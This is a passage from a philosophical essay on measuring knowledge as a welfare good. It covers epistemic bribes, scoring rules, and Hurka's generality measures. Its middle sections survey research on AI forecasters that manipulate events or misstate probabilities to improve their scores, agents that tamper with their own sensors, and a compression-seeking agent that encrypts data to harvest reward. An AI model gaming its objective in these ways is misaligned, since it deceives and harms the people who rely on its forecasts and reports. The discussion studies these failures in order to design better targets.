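Joyce and Weatherson think that the arithmetic is correct but applied to the wrong list of propositions. Anyone with credences about eleven children is also committed to credences about combinations of claims about them. One such combination is the claim that the child is on the grass if and only if the first summerhouse child comes out. Honest Emily gives it a credence of 0.5. After the bribe she gives it a credence of 0, although it is true, so she has a second false belief, which Greaves did not count. The bribe makes Emily more accurate about some other combinations. For example, honest Emily gives a credence of 0.25 to the claim that the first two summerhouse children will both come out, whereas after the bribe she is certain of it and right.

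Joyce and Weatherson count everything, starting with the 2,048 (2¹¹) complete descriptions of what all eleven children do. Honest Emily rules out the 1,024 in which nobody is on the grass and gives each of the others a credence of 1/1,024. Her squared errors over all the descriptions add up to 1,023/1,024, or just under 1. Emily after the bribe is certain of one description, in which the grass is empty and everyone else comes out. That description is false, which adds 1 to her total, and her zero credence in the true description adds another 1. Her total is 2, so the bribe has made her slightly more than twice as inaccurate.

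They also prove that the ranking is the same over all 2²⁰⁴⁸ propositions that can be built from these descriptions. The average squared error is just under 0.25 for the honest belief and 0.5 for the false one. The false belief scores 0.5 because half of the propositions have different truth values on the real description and the one Emily accepts, and she is completely wrong about all of those. No coherent set of credences can score worse than 0.5, so adding more children to the summerhouse would not make the bribe attractive.

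Joyce and Weatherson have a reason to use the longer list even if we set aside cases like Greaves's imps. Ankita and Bojan forecast rain for a week. Ankita expects one storm, with a 75% chance that it comes on Wednesday and a 25% chance that it comes on Thursday. Bojan expects no rain at all. The storm comes on Thursday. Scored day by day, Ankita's squared errors add up to 1.125 and Bojan's to 1, so she scores worse even though she was right that there would be a storm. Scoring the claim that a storm would come at some point in the week would give her credit for that.

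Their proof covers only bribes that require certainty in a complete and false description. Suppose Emily instead lowers her credence in the child on the grass from 1 to 1 − d, and matches her other credences to the chances that result. Her expected score, averaged over every proposition about the children, is then

¼ × [1 − (1 + d²)ⁿ(1 − 2d²)/2ⁿ]

Setting d at 0 gives the honest score, and setting it at 1 gives 0.5. With ten summerhouse children, a drop of 0.6 gives about 0.2485, slightly better than the honest score of 0.2498. So even on the longer list, Emily does better by giving a credence of only 0.4 to a child she can plainly see. Some drop gives a better score than honesty whenever there are at least three children in the summerhouse. Joyce and Weatherson suspected that believers could often gain accuracy by departing from their evidence, and gave an example without trying to answer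 it. In it, Ankita has a credence of 0.9 in one claim and 0.5 in another, both matching the chances. If she raises the 0.9 to 0.91, the other claim becomes certain, and her expected score falls from 0.34 to about 0.09.

The longer list also conflicts with the repairs for padding. Most of its propositions are compounds like "it is raining or the moon is cheese", which Hurka's kinds and the Core filter discount or remove because they add so little to what a person knows. If a knowledge target leaves out the compounds, something close to Greaves's list of eleven comes back, and the target again rewards the one false belief that makes the others accurate. Joyce and Weatherson allow that someone might have practical reasons to prefer accuracy about the claims that stand out, but they deny that this could be an epistemic reason. Someone designing a target for human welfare might well have such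 practical reasons, since errors about trillions of unstated compounds are unlikely to make anyone's life worse.

### Judging the belief and judging the act of adopting it

Konek and Levinstein keep the short list but reject Greaves's way of evaluating beliefs. They appeal to direction of fit, the idea that acts are good insofar as they improve the world, and beliefs insofar as they fit the world as it is.

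Konek and Levinstein therefore argue that Emily's credences and her act of adopting them need separate assessments. Suppose she has taken the bribe. She knows that a person who was certain of all eleven children would be perfectly accurate, and that she herself is wrong about one. By her own estimate, another set of credences is better than hers, and they say that this makes her irrational. If she tried to move to the better set, the summerhouse children would start rolling dice and she would end up less accurate. But Konek and Levinstein think this effect of her act has no bearing on whether her credences are rational.

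They compare two ways of making sure someone likes a birthday present. One is to find out what she wants and buy it. The other is to buy her socks and slip her a pill that makes her want socks. The pill probably produces a better match between the present and her desires, but nobody would call it a good way of choosing presents. Similarly, they say, rational belief aims at a match achieved by fitting credences to the facts.

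If Emily is certain that nobody is on the grass, then by her own credences her beliefs are perfectly accurate, and she has no reason to prefer any others. To avoid this result, Konek and Levinstein add a principle that she should estimate accuracy from the objective chances when she knows them, even if her credences differ from them. They concede that the principle would fail if the bribe required a false belief about the chances themselves. The verdict on Emily therefore depends on her still having some grasp of the evidence that her credences go against.

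Carr, in *Epistemic Utility Theory and the Aim of Belief*, has a more basic doubt about scoring beliefs in this way. In Carr's example, a perfectly reliable yoga teacher tells you that your chance of managing a handstand will equal your credence that you will. If you begin with a credence of 0.5, this gives you no reason to change it. But if you care about the effects of your belief, you should move to 0 or 1. A credence of 1 makes the handstand certain and a credence of 0 makes failure certain, so both score a perfect 0, while 0.5 scores 0.25. Carr thinks it absurd that the same evidence should support complete confidence and complete disbelief but nothing in between.

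The Savage version instead ignores the effects of believing. From a starting credence of 0.5, the expected score is 0.5 for being certain of success and 0.25 for staying at 0.5. Lower scores are better, so staying at 0.5 looks better. Yet you know that if you became certain, you would be exactly right. Carr concludes that the expected score for certainty cannot measure the accuracy you should expect your beliefs to have. It includes situations in which you fail the handstand while certain of success, and the teacher has told you that there are none. A set of credences can fit a world in which nobody holds it, much as a map can be accurate when nobody carries it, but Carr finds it unclear why a person who wants accurate beliefs should care.

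This challenges Konek and Levinstein's account of Emily. After taking the bribe, she ought to prefer credences that she could never hold while they were accurate, because holding them would change what the children do. Carr accepts that rational people follow their evidence and don't change the world to fit their beliefs, and so would presumably agree that Emily should refuse the bribe. But Carr thinks this means giving up the idea that rationality consists in aiming at accuracy, and that anyone who keeps the rules of epistemic decision theory needs a new explanation of why people should follow them.

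### Trades between propositions

Another response is to deny that gaining many accurate beliefs can justify adopting a false one. Berker (2013), in *Epistemic Teleology and the Separateness of Propositions*, attacks the widespread assumption that what people ought to believe depends on the value of the resulting states of mind, such as having true beliefs. In ethics, critics of utilitarianism complain that it permits sacrificing one person whenever others gain enough, and so ignores the separateness of persons. Berker similarly argues that whether a person should believe one proposition has nothing to do with whether believing it would lead to true beliefs about other propositions. Berker thinks this objection is even stronger than the one in ethics, where some philosophers defend the sacrifice.

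This gives the ordinary verdict on Emily, because the ten other children are irrelevant to whether there is a child on the grass. *Tradeoffs, Self-Promotion, and Epistemic Teleology* describes a view that keeps truth as the goal, on which people ought to believe what fits their evidence because doing so maximises their chances of reaching the truth. That justification fails in the garden, even if the rule is still right, because Emily gets a worse total by following the evidence than by defying it.

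Joyce and Weatherson think Berker's argument proves too much. Suppose Bojan gives a credence of 0.4 to rain next week and also 0.4 to no rain. One of these is 0.4 from the truth and the other is 0.6, so the average squared error is 0.26. Moving both to 0.5 would reduce it to 0.25 whatever the weather does. But his credence in whichever claim is false would become less accurate, rising from 0.4 to 0.5. If gains on one proposition can never justify a loss on another, Bojan can refuse the advice to move to 0.5, which Joyce and Weatherson think is plainly sound. Berker could reply that Bojan should change his credences because they do not make sense together, whatever happens to the average. Joyce and Weatherson doubt that any argument for coherent credences would survive a strict ban on such trade-offs, though they do not go through the arguments.

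Other trades look acceptable. In *Belief downloaders and epistemic bribes*, Schwarz compares Emily with a case from the philosopher David Christensen. An amateur fish enthusiast meets an expert at a party and has a device that finds a point on which they disagree and replaces the amateur's belief with the expert's. Christensen thought it rational to use the device, and Schwarz is inclined to agree. But the device cannot change just one belief. Suppose the amateur thinks that emperor angelfish have green stripes, because of a badly printed picture in a book. To keep the amateur's beliefs coherent, the device must also remove others, perhaps including the true belief that some angelfish have green stripes and the true memory of the picture. It makes up for these losses by adding new true beliefs about fish.

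Greaves, Carr, and Konek and Levinstein all treat it as crucial that Emily's belief changes the facts, while the amateur's does not. Schwarz thinks another difference is the important one. If Emily still seems to see a child, thinks nothing is wrong with her eyes, and is certain that no child is there, her beliefs clash with her experience, which is irrational however many truths she gets in return. The bribe could avoid the clash by also making her believe that she has taken a drug that makes people hallucinate children. Schwarz is less sure about this version but still thinks it irrational. One explanation Schwarz offers is that beliefs about whether our senses are reliable matter so much to the rest of our thinking that ten truths about who comes out to play cannot make up for a mistake about that, whereas truths about fish can make up for a mistake about fish.

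That explanation is plausible, but it only raises the number of truths needed to justify the trade. If a belief in the reliability of one's senses is worth a thousand ordinary truths, an optimiser would still give it up if there were enough children in the summerhouse. Many false beliefs would also affect nothing so important, as when the children read Emily's mind for her opinion about angelfish instead.

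### Promoting other people's knowledge

These replies mostly concern what it is rational for Emily to believe, whereas someone who wants to promote her knowledge is choosing what to do. Konek and Levinstein say that if accuracy were all Emily wanted, taking the bribe would be her best option. They class it with building the Large Hadron Collider or reading a sister's diary, which are ways of becoming better informed and can be criticized only on practical grounds. If Emily is irrational once she has taken the bribe, her state of mind is at fault, and a benefactor who put her in that state would not share it. The benefactor could believe, correctly and on good evidence, that there is a child on the grass and that Emily's mistake will bring out ten more.

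On the simple target that counts true beliefs, honest Emily has one about the children and deceived Emily has ten. Subtracting one for her false belief leaves nine. Requiring knowledge may not help either. If Emily knows how the children decide and knows her own mind, she can work out that they will come out, for much the same reason that Leila's friend can know that a library book will go back on Friday. Kagan suggests that a false belief held against the evidence is bad for a person. That would count against deceiving Emily, but with ten children the benefactor can accept any harm that is outweighed by nine true beliefs.

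The benefactor can also remove the irrationality. Suppose Emily comes into the garden with her eyes shut, and a guide who has always been truthful tells her that the grass is empty. She believes the guide, and the other children come out. Her belief fits her evidence and does not conflict with anything she sees. She has not traded one proposition against another, because she did not know about the bargain. Berker's rule, Schwarz's point about experience and Konek and Levinstein's test of rationality therefore give no grounds for criticising her. By lying to her, the guide has made her beliefs about as accurate as they were in Greaves's story.

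When a benefactor is choosing, the truths can go to someone other than the person who is deceived. A psychologist might tell forty volunteers that an experiment tests their memory when it really tests their honesty, and a thousand readers might learn from the result. Many people think such studies are acceptable if the deception is harmless and the volunteers hear the truth afterwards. They would object to deceiving the volunteers for life, however many readers there were, because it would be unfair to the volunteers. A total of everyone's true beliefs takes no account of this separateness of persons.

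Hurka's stronger duty not to destroy knowledge would protect Emily when she can see the child, since the bribe takes away something she knows. It would not protect her when her eyes are shut, because she has no knowledge of the child to lose. A duty not to deceive people would cover both cases, but it concerns how the guide treats Emily, and the guide could break it while raising her score.

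## Forecasters and learning machines that alter what they are scored on

Emily's beliefs changed the world because the imps could read her mind. Public forecasts also change it, because people hear them and act on them. If a respected analyst says that a bank is about to fail, customers withdraw their money and the bank may fail as a result. Researchers call such forecasts performative. A forecaster with an accuracy target can raise its score by announcing whatever makes events easier to predict. It can do this with a single proposition, whereas Greaves's case needed a garden full of children.

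### Forecasts that influence events

A scoring rule is proper if forecasters expect their best score when they announce what they really believe, and strictly proper if every other announcement does worse. The Brier score is strictly proper as long as forecasts have no effect on events. If the chance of an event is q and a forecaster announces p, the expected Brier loss is

L = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

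Here (p − q)² measures the forecaster's error, and q(1 − q) measures how unpredictable the event is. A forecaster who cannot change q does best by announcing q.

Now suppose a town hopes to hold a street festival, and more volunteers sign up the likelier it looks. Announcing p makes the chance of the festival

q = 0.4 + 0.5p

A forecast is a fixed point if it is still correct once people have heard it. Here the only fixed point is 0.8, with an expected loss of 0.16. If the forecaster instead announces that the festival is certain, the chance rises to 0.9 and the expected loss is 0.01 + 0.09, or 0.10. The forecaster scores better by saying something it knows to be wrong, because the error adds only 0.01 to the loss, while making the festival easier to predict reduces it by 0.07.

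The same calculation applies to anyone who believes the forecast. If 1,000 residents adopt the credence the forecaster announces, each has an expected loss of 0.10 after the exaggerated forecast and 0.16 after the honest one. A benefactor who wanted the residents to have accurate credences, and measured accuracy by the Brier score, would therefore exaggerate too.

Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, asked whether audits would prevent this. In one version of Chan's model, the event's starting chance moves part of the way towards the forecast. The festival fits this version, since its starting chance of 0.8 moves halfway to the forecast. The further the forecast is from the starting chance, the more likely an audit is to catch and penalise the forecaster. Chan proved that no strictly proper scoring rule makes honest forecasting the best strategy, however large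 the penalty, unless the starting chance is exactly 0.5 or the outcome is certain.

The festival example shows why. Suppose an audit catches the forecaster with probability (p − 0.8)², and the penalty for being caught is c. The forecaster's best announcement is then 0.8 + 0.15/c, capped at 1. A penalty of 1 lowers it to 0.95, and a penalty of 10 lowers it to 0.815. Heavier penalties shrink the exaggeration but never remove it, because as the exaggeration gets smaller, the chance of being caught falls faster than the gain.

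Chan counts a forecast as honest if it matches the event's chance before anyone heard the forecast. An honest forecast may not be a fixed point, because announcing it can change that chance. In another version of the model, confident forecasts make events less predictable, as when supporters of a candidate who seems certain to win stay home. If the candidate's chance was 0.8, announcing 0.8 lowers it to about 0.69, so the forecast is no longer accurate.

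Chan proposes paying the forecaster a flat fee and keeping the audits. The forecaster then gains nothing by manipulating events, and can avoid the penalty for a failed audit by being honest. This could work for a salaried expert. Chan admits that it is unclear how to penalize an algorithm this way, and that the audit works only if someone can tell how far a forecast was from the true probability.

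Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, used fixed points as their standard of honesty. They proved that under fairly mild assumptions, the announcement with the best expected score is almost never a fixed point. In one of their examples, a newspaper's AI forecasts whether a bank will suffer a run, and readers respond so that the chance becomes

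q = p − 1.5(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9)

The fixed points are 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9. Forecasts of 0.1 and 0.9 both have an expected Brier loss of 0.09. But the AI would get its best score by announcing that a run is certain. That would raise the chance of a run to about 0.95, probably ruining the bank, and lower the expected loss to about 0.05.

Oesterheld and colleagues showed how to design a scoring rule under which a forecaster's best announcement is as close to honest as anyone likes, provided there are only two possible outcomes, such as a run or no run, and a known limit to how strongly forecasts affect events. But they also proved that the stakes under any such rule have to vary enormously. A human expert might gain millions of dollars for accuracy on probabilities near two-thirds and a few cents for accuracy on probabilities near one-half.

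With three or more outcomes, no proper scoring rule can guarantee that a forecast will be nearly honest, and the possible error grows with the forecast's influence. In a simulation of 948 simple worlds, each with five possible outcomes, the average distance between the announced probabilities and the resulting ones was 0.10 under the Brier score. Errors above 5 to 10% were common, though nobody knows how closely those worlds resemble real markets or elections.

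Oesterheld and colleagues had more success with training in which the forecaster treats the current chance as fixed, moves its forecast to match, and repeats this once people have reacted. For the festival, a forecast of 0.5 produces a chance of 0.65, a forecast of 0.65 produces 0.725, and the forecasts approach 0.8. This training leads to honest forecasts and gives the forecaster no incentive to favor one fixed point over another. For the bank, any starting forecast below 0.6 leads to 0.1 and any above 0.6 leads to 0.9, so the bank's survival could depend on an arbitrary first guess.

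### Forecasts about what would happen if

Sometimes no forecast can be correct. Suppose officials impose social distancing only if the forecast chance of a Covid wave is above 0.5, and the wave is certain without distancing and impossible with it. A forecast above 0.5 then prevents the wave, while a forecast of 0.5 or less lets it happen.

*Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) uses a case like this to argue for conditional forecasts. The forecaster should say that there will be a wave without distancing and none with it. This forecast is correct whatever the officials do, because it affects the number of cases only through their decision.

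But conditional forecasts create a new opportunity to cheat. In a medical version of one of their examples, a patient has a 50% chance of recovery with treatment A and a 25% chance with treatment B, and the doctor chooses whichever treatment has the better forecast. An honest forecaster has an expected Brier loss of 0.25, because recovery with A is a coin toss. A forecaster who says that A has only a 20% chance gets the doctor to choose B, and then has an expected loss of about 0.19. Nobody discovers the lie because the patient never receives A, and the patient's chance of recovery has halved. Boeken and colleagues proved that ordinary scoring rules cannot generally prevent such manipulation.

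One of two proposed ways around the problem is to pay the forecaster according to how well the decision turns out, with a bonus for accuracy too small to make a worse decision worthwhile. This requires knowing at least roughly how much the options differ.

The other is to score only the error, (p − q)², and ignore how unpredictable the event is. In the festival example, the honest forecast then does better, with a loss of 0 against 0.01 for the exaggeration. The scorer does not know q, but can estimate the error from repeated outcomes under the same forecast, and Boeken and colleagues give a formula that is right on average even for small samples. The lie about treatment A would no longer improve the forecaster's score, but it would not worsen it either.

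This second method may keep advisers honest, but it would be a poor measure of how much anyone knows. It assigns no error to someone who gives a credence of 0.5 to a fair coin landing heads, and none to someone who has seen how the coin landed. A knowledge target ought to favour the person who looked. The ordinary Brier score does, since looking reduces the loss from 0.25 to 0. But rigging the coin to land heads and telling people so reduces the loss by the same amount, so the same part of the score rewards both learning and interference.

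### Agents that control what they see

Some researchers have proposed rewarding a machine for its own predictions or discoveries. These targets measure the machine's knowledge, so it could meet them perfectly while everyone around it stayed ignorant. They are still relevant to a theory of human well-being because someone could apply the same measures to people.

In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, Ring and Orseau imagined agents with unlimited computing power that consider every computable world consistent with what they have seen so far. Each agent has a delusion box, a device that can replace input from the outside world with anything the agent chooses. The box represents the many ways a real machine might tamper with its own sensors.

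The prediction-seeking agent scores 1 each time it correctly predicts its next input and 0 otherwise. Once it is confident that it has a delusion box, it programs the box to show something predictable, such as an endless row of zeros, because the outside world might surprise it. A reward-seeking agent also uses the box, to set its reward signal to the maximum, but it can still observe the outside world, which the prediction-seeking agent has to block out.

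The knowledge-seeking agent tries to rule out as many possible worlds as it can. Suppose 16 equally probable worlds fit what it has seen, and all of them contain a delusion box. If the agent sets the box to show zeros, it will see zeros in all 16 worlds and rule out none. If it looks outside the box, an observation that half of the worlds predict will leave only eight, and another could leave four. The agent may use the box occasionally, but not constantly. Ring and Orseau's argument covers only an agent that plans with full knowledge of its world, but they expect a learning agent to behave similarly.

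People could end up in the prediction-seeking agent's position without a delusion box. If a government scored its citizens on how often they correctly predicted what they would see next, they could score almost perfectly by sitting in a dark room. Scoring them on how many possibilities they had ruled out would give them a reason to leave the room, but not to go anywhere in particular. They could rule out possibilities very quickly by watching a screen of random dots, since nobody can predict the next dot, or by counting grains of sand. Of Ring and Orseau's agents, only the knowledge-seeker has a goal that depends on the outside world, but that goal does not favor the parts people would think worth knowing.

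### A reward for compressing the world

The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber has a proposal that avoids both the dark room and the random dots. In *Driven by Compression Progress* (2008), he treats a shorter description of some data as a better explanation of it. Newton's law of gravity, for example, makes it possible to describe the paths of many falling apples with far less information than a separate record of each would need. Schmidhuber's agent stores everything it has ever observed, looks for shorter ways to describe it, and receives a reward whenever it finds one:

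reward = (bits needed to describe the history by the old method) − (bits needed by the new method)

The agent is rewarded only for shortening its description, not for having a short one. In a dark room, the description soon becomes as short as it can be, and the rewards stop. White noise brings no reward either, because it has no pattern to find. The agent should therefore look for data that it cannot yet compress but could learn to. Schmidhuber thinks this drive explains a great deal of human curiosity, including much of science, art, music and humour.

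At the 2009 Singularity Summit, a conference on the future of AI, he proposed compression progress as the best and most moral goal for an AI. According to the Alignment Forum's *unforeseen maximum*, Eliezer Yudkowsky replied from the audience that such an AI would do something quite different from science and art. Yudkowsky later retold the story in *AI Alignment*, a talk from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where he works.

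In his objection, the agent builds a device that writes out a million ones and encrypts them with a random 256-bit key, which the device keeps hidden. The agent sees only the encrypted stream and can find no pattern in it, so it needs about a million bits to record it. Then the device reveals the key. The agent can now describe the whole stream as a million ones encrypted with that key, which takes 256 bits for the key plus a short program. It has saved nearly a million bits, and it can start again with a new key.

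The agent has learned only a random number and the fact that it had hidden a row of ones from itself. It resembles Treanor's Jones, who uses his tape measure to create new facts to memorise, except that Jones does not have to hide anything. The number of laws of physics to discover may be limited, but the agent will not run out of keys, and a bigger device would save more bits at a time.

MIRI's transcript uses the episode to illustrate why people struggle to foresee what will maximise a score. Someone who likes science and art, and notices that both involve compression, will think of those first. Spending time on an encryption device is so unappealing that the idea may never occur to them, but that would not keep a machine searching for the highest reward from considering it.

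### Whether the objection depends on computing power

*Compression Progress, Pseudorandomness, & Hyperbolic Discounting* (Looks, 2010) discusses a similar objection by Steve Rayhawk. A pseudorandom number generator turns a short random seed into a much longer sequence that looks random. If the agent sees the sequence first and the seed afterwards, it makes a great deal of compression progress, though most people would find this very dull.

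Looks points out that this depends on what counts as a short description. Before it sees the seed, the agent could describe the sequence as the output of the generator for whichever seed matches its first few hundred digits. A program could find that seed by trying them all. If running time is ignored, this description is about as short as one that contains the seed, so the agent gains almost nothing by learning the seed. If there is a small penalty that grows with the logarithm of running time, the gain is still tiny, roughly 8 bits for a 256-bit seed. The same reasoning would apply to Yudkowsky's keys.

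A real machine cannot try 2²⁵⁶ seeds, so it would not find the short description until someone supplied the seed. The defence therefore works only for agents that nobody can build. Schmidhuber designed his reward for agents with limited computing power, and an agent with unlimited power would need it much less.

Looks suggests weighting compression progress by how important the data are, so that progress on books or pictures of human faces would earn some reward and progress on pseudorandom sequences would earn none. Looks calls this less elegant but perhaps more practical. The weighting could stop the agent from encrypting rows of ones, but somebody has to choose the weights carefully. If books have a high weight, the agent could encrypt a book it has already read and then reveal the key to itself. The weights would therefore have to depend on what is new in the data as well as on its type.

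Looks's other caveat is that experiments suggest people and many animals value a reward r that is t steps away at roughly r/(1 + t). Someone who can have 10 units now or 15 at the next step will take the 10, since the 15 are worth only 7.5 to them now. But five steps earlier, the same person would have preferred to wait for the 15, because 15/7 is more than 10/6. Such a person will often spoil a large pleasure by taking a smaller one too soon. Looks thinks this is why people like experiences that limit how fast they can consume them, even if the total reward is smaller.

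A detective novelist, for example, hides a pattern in the events and reveals it in the last chapter, when many puzzling details suddenly make sense. This is somewhat like Yudkowsky's device, and readers enjoy it. But they would soon tire of a book in which every chapter was gibberish ending with a password. A good novel also has people and motives in it, which is roughly what Looks's weights would reward.

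### Interestingness as expected progress

Schmidhuber has continued to work on the idea. *Interestingness as an Inductive Heuristic for Future Compression Progress* (Herrmann and Schmidhuber, 2026) considers machines that generate their own problems and then learn from them. Such a machine has to choose a problem before it knows what it will learn, so a reward that arrives after the learning comes too late to guide the choice. The paper therefore defines interestingness as the compression progress the machine can expect from further effort.

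They compare this with other measures. If there are few enough things to see, a machine that looks for things it has rarely seen will eventually have seen everything about equally often and stop learning. A machine that looks for things it predicts badly will get stuck in front of a television showing static. Measuring how much an observation changes the machine's beliefs avoids this problem, but, like Schmidhuber's original reward, it can usually be calculated only after the machine has made the observation and learned from it.

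Their main result concerns when a machine should give up searching for shorter descriptions of some data. The machine searches by trying more and more complex explanations. Under two standard assumptions about what data it is likely to meet, the chance of a further breakthrough roughly halves with each extra bit of complexity since the last one. The size and frequency of earlier breakthroughs make little difference. Under a third assumption, which favours data that a program can produce quickly, there is almost no chance of a further breakthrough.

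These proofs involve running times that no physical computer could manage, so Herrmann and Schmidhuber also ran every program up to a certain length in three very simple computing systems. The smallest experiment covered about 34 million programs and the largest 2.3 billion. Recent progress predicted further progress in all three systems. Where the theory had predicted almost no further progress, the experiments found more.

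This rule may offer little protection against Yudkowsky's device. The encrypted stream yields no progress for a long time, so a machine that didn't expect the key would abandon the stream as boring before the key appeared. But this machine built the device and can predict that the key is coming. Even if it couldn't, the rule would probably favour staying for the next key once one had produced an enormous saving.

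The key also seems to count as interesting under Herrmann and Schmidhuber's account of new data. New data may be random, contain a pattern of its own, or help the machine shorten its description of things it has already stored. They consider the last kind the most interesting, and a key that suddenly lets the machine shorten its description of a million stored bits is almost a perfect example.

They consider the complaint that their measure ignores what the data are about, and answer that a machine can use the content to improve its forecast of future progress. It might learn that noisy data rarely yield much progress, while long study of mathematical proofs does. That would make the machine better at finding compression progress, but it would still have no reason to value progress on a proof above progress on an encrypted row of ones. Looks's weights address the objection directly by allowing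 one saving to count for more than another of the same size.

Another measure that Herrmann and Schmidhuber discuss comes closer to doing this. Some researchers ask a language model which tasks are interesting, on the grounds that it has learned from its training data what humans consider worth doing. A language model would probably rate an encrypted string of a million ones as dull, whether or not it had the key. Herrmann and Schmidhuber doubt that this is enough for a machine that has to improve itself, since what teaches a person something may not teach a machine anything. For a target that concerns human knowledge, however, human ideas about what is interesting are a sensible place to start. An optimiser could still search for dull things that the language model mistakenly rated highly.

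### Curiosity and truth-seeking as goals for an AI

When Elon Musk launched his AI company xAI in 2023, he suggested that an AI with the goal of understanding the universe, made as curious and truth-seeking as possible, would be safe for people because it would find humanity interesting and want to keep it. The writer Scott Alexander criticised the plan on his blog, *Astral Codex Ten*. One difficulty is that an AI could find people interesting, as biologists find fruit flies interesting, without caring how well their lives went.

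"Interesting" also needs a definition before it can serve as a goal. If it means compression progress, an encryption device may be more interesting than humanity. Even an AI that shared people's sense of what is interesting would be pursuing its own knowledge, and it could understand the whole universe without telling anyone what it found.

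## Hurka's proposal: weighting knowledge by generality and explanatory reach

Ranking knowledge by significance requires a reason to place a physical law above the number of blades of grass in a lawn. Hurka takes his reason from the moral philosopher W. D. Ross, who in 1930 counted knowledge among four things good in themselves, below virtue and above pleasure. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *William David Ross*, Ross thought knowledge of general principles "intellectually more valuable than knowledge of isolated matters of fact". On this view, the more facts a principle explains, or could explain, the better it is to know.

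Hurka turned this idea into a measure in his book *Perfectionism* (1993), returned to it in a 2020 paper, and presented an updated version in his Uehiro Lectures in March 2024. The book starts from Aristotle's view that rationality is essential to human beings. If knowledge is good because it exercises reason, its value should depend on its form (how far a truth extends and how it connects with other truths) rather than its subject.

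Hurka's proposal may not be a theory of well-being. Von Kriegstein (2024), in *Perfection and Success*, notes that Hurka would object to the label, since he has repeatedly argued against concepts like "good for". But in *The Best Things in Life* Hurka wrote freely about benefits and about what is best for the person who has it, as Richard Kraut observed in his review for Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews. Either way, anyone who thinks knowledge is a welfare good can use Hurka's measure.

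Hurka thinks that Ross confused how many facts a principle could explain with whether a person's knowledge forms a system. The first depends only on the principle, while the second depends on whether the person has done any explaining. Hurka therefore measures them separately.

### Intrinsic generality

The first measure, intrinsic generality, is how much a truth covers in space, time and number of objects. Laws of motion that hold everywhere have more of it than a law about falling bodies on Earth, and a count of the blades of grass in one lawn has hardly any. Hurka gives two reasons for valuing it. The first is that thinking about distant places and times uses rational powers that other animals lack. The second is that if knowledge is a match between a mind and the world, a mind that takes in more of the world achieves more of a match. He suspects that knowing a particular but remote fact,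 such as an event in ancient Rome or the chemical composition of a distant star, has a similar value.

The value of knowing a truth cannot rise in proportion to the truth's extent. The observable universe contains roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms, so a law covering all of them would then be worth 10⁸⁰ times as much as a fact about one. Hurka finds such ratios incredible, and concludes that each increase in extent must add less value than the one before and that the total value must have an upper limit. He also suggests that it may be better to know the individual things a truth covers than to know the truth only as an abstract generalisation, which would limit the value of laws further.

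The limit applies to each truth separately, so it would not stop an optimiser from collecting many very general truths, such as "no planet is a teaspoon", "no star is a teaspoon" and "no galaxy is a teaspoon". Each covers a large part of the universe and takes about a second to learn, much like the obvious claims that gave GPT-2 a high FActScore. Rewarding intrinsic generality would discourage an optimiser from collecting facts about a beach, but it would not lead it to learn physics.

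Kauppinen thinks this kind of generality does not make a person's life go any better. He writes that knowing the salt content of the Atlantic is in itself no better for him than knowing the salt content of a rock pool in West Cork. Kraut had similarly objected that even if there were lawns in the farthest corners of the universe, the total number of blades of grass would be no more worth knowing than the number in one garden.

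Hurka's second measure already gives credit for the ways the Atlantic figure helps to explain other things, such as how the ocean circulates. To test the first measure alone, we have to imagine someone who memorises both figures and uses neither. It is then hard to see how the extra water makes the Atlantic figure more valuable to know. Hurka could reply that the difference in value is real but too small to notice. That would protect the claim that extent matters, but if the difference in value is too small to notice even between a rock pool and an ocean, extent can't explain much of why physics is so much better to know than facts about grass.

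Hurka himself doesn't put much weight on intrinsic generality. He is reasonably confident that it counts for something, but unsure how to define it or how much it matters. Moore reports Hurka's suggestion that explanatory reach may matter more.

### Relative generality

A truth's relative generality is the number of other truths that a person has used it to explain. The grass count has no relative generality either, since it explains nothing, but a truth with little intrinsic generality can have high relative generality. Hurka once hiked near a pond in Ontario that university biologists were studying. Their knowledge had little intrinsic generality because it concerned a single pond, but they could explain how a change in the water's temperature affected one species after another. A historian can likewise use one battle or court decision to explain many later events.

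For knowledge, Hurka leans towards counting only what a truth helps someone to understand at the time. Explanations that the person has forgotten, or has not yet thought of, then add nothing to the truth's current value. An optimiser therefore could not show people a million explanations once and have them count towards the target for ever.

He illustrates the measure with a simple model. Each item of knowledge gets one unit for itself, plus one for every other item the person has used it to explain. Seven unconnected truths therefore score 7. If one truth explains the other six, it scores 7 and the others score 1 each, for a total of 13. In a three-level tree, the top truth explains two in the middle, and each of those explains two at the bottom. The four bottom truths score 1 each, the two middle ones score 3 each, and the top one scores 7 because it explains all six below it, for a total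 of 17.

This reverses one of the bad results of the simplest target, because a small body of connected knowledge now outscores a larger number of digits. When each resident of a town learns a hundred digits of pi, the digits score 100 units, because none of them explains another. If a course on vaccines teaches 31 truths arranged in a similar tree with five levels, they score 129 units. An optimiser might still choose the leaflets about pi because they take less time.

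Kraut worried that the measure, in its earlier form, favours whichever discipline has the longest chains of explanation. Theoretical physicists and perhaps a few philosophers would then have the best lives. A biographer of Hitler, who explains events by accidental combinations of circumstances and distrusts general laws, would have less valuable knowledge. Kraut was right to worry about long chains, but Hurka partly answers him with the examples of the pond and the historian, which show that a narrow subject can have plenty of explanatory structure. Hurka also says that people can have valuable understanding of car engines, 1960s popular music or a friend's personality.

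### Long chains

Suppose that seven truths form a single chain, in which the first explains the second, the second explains the third, and so on. The last truth earns 1 unit, the one before it earns 2, and the first earns 7, so the total is 28. That is the most that any seven truths can score. Two truths cannot explain each other, so each pair can contribute at most one unit of explanation, and in a chain every pair does. For n truths in a chain the total is

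n + n(n − 1)/2 = n(n + 1)/2

The gap between a chain and the other arrangements widens quickly as the number of truths grows.

| Arrangement | 7 truths | 1,023 truths |
|---|---|---|
| Unconnected | 7 | 1,023 |
| One truth explains all the others | 13 | 2,045 |
| Tree in which each truth explains two below it | 17 | 9,217 |
| Single chain | 28 | 523,776 |

The easiest long chains to produce are artificial. Someone could set up 1,023 dominoes in a row and push the first. The fall of each domino explains the fall of the next, so a spectator who kept track of them all would earn 523,776 units, 256 times as much as a scientist who used one law to explain 1,022 different phenomena. Artificial derivations, in which each line follows from the one before, would earn just as much if deriving a line counts as explaining it.

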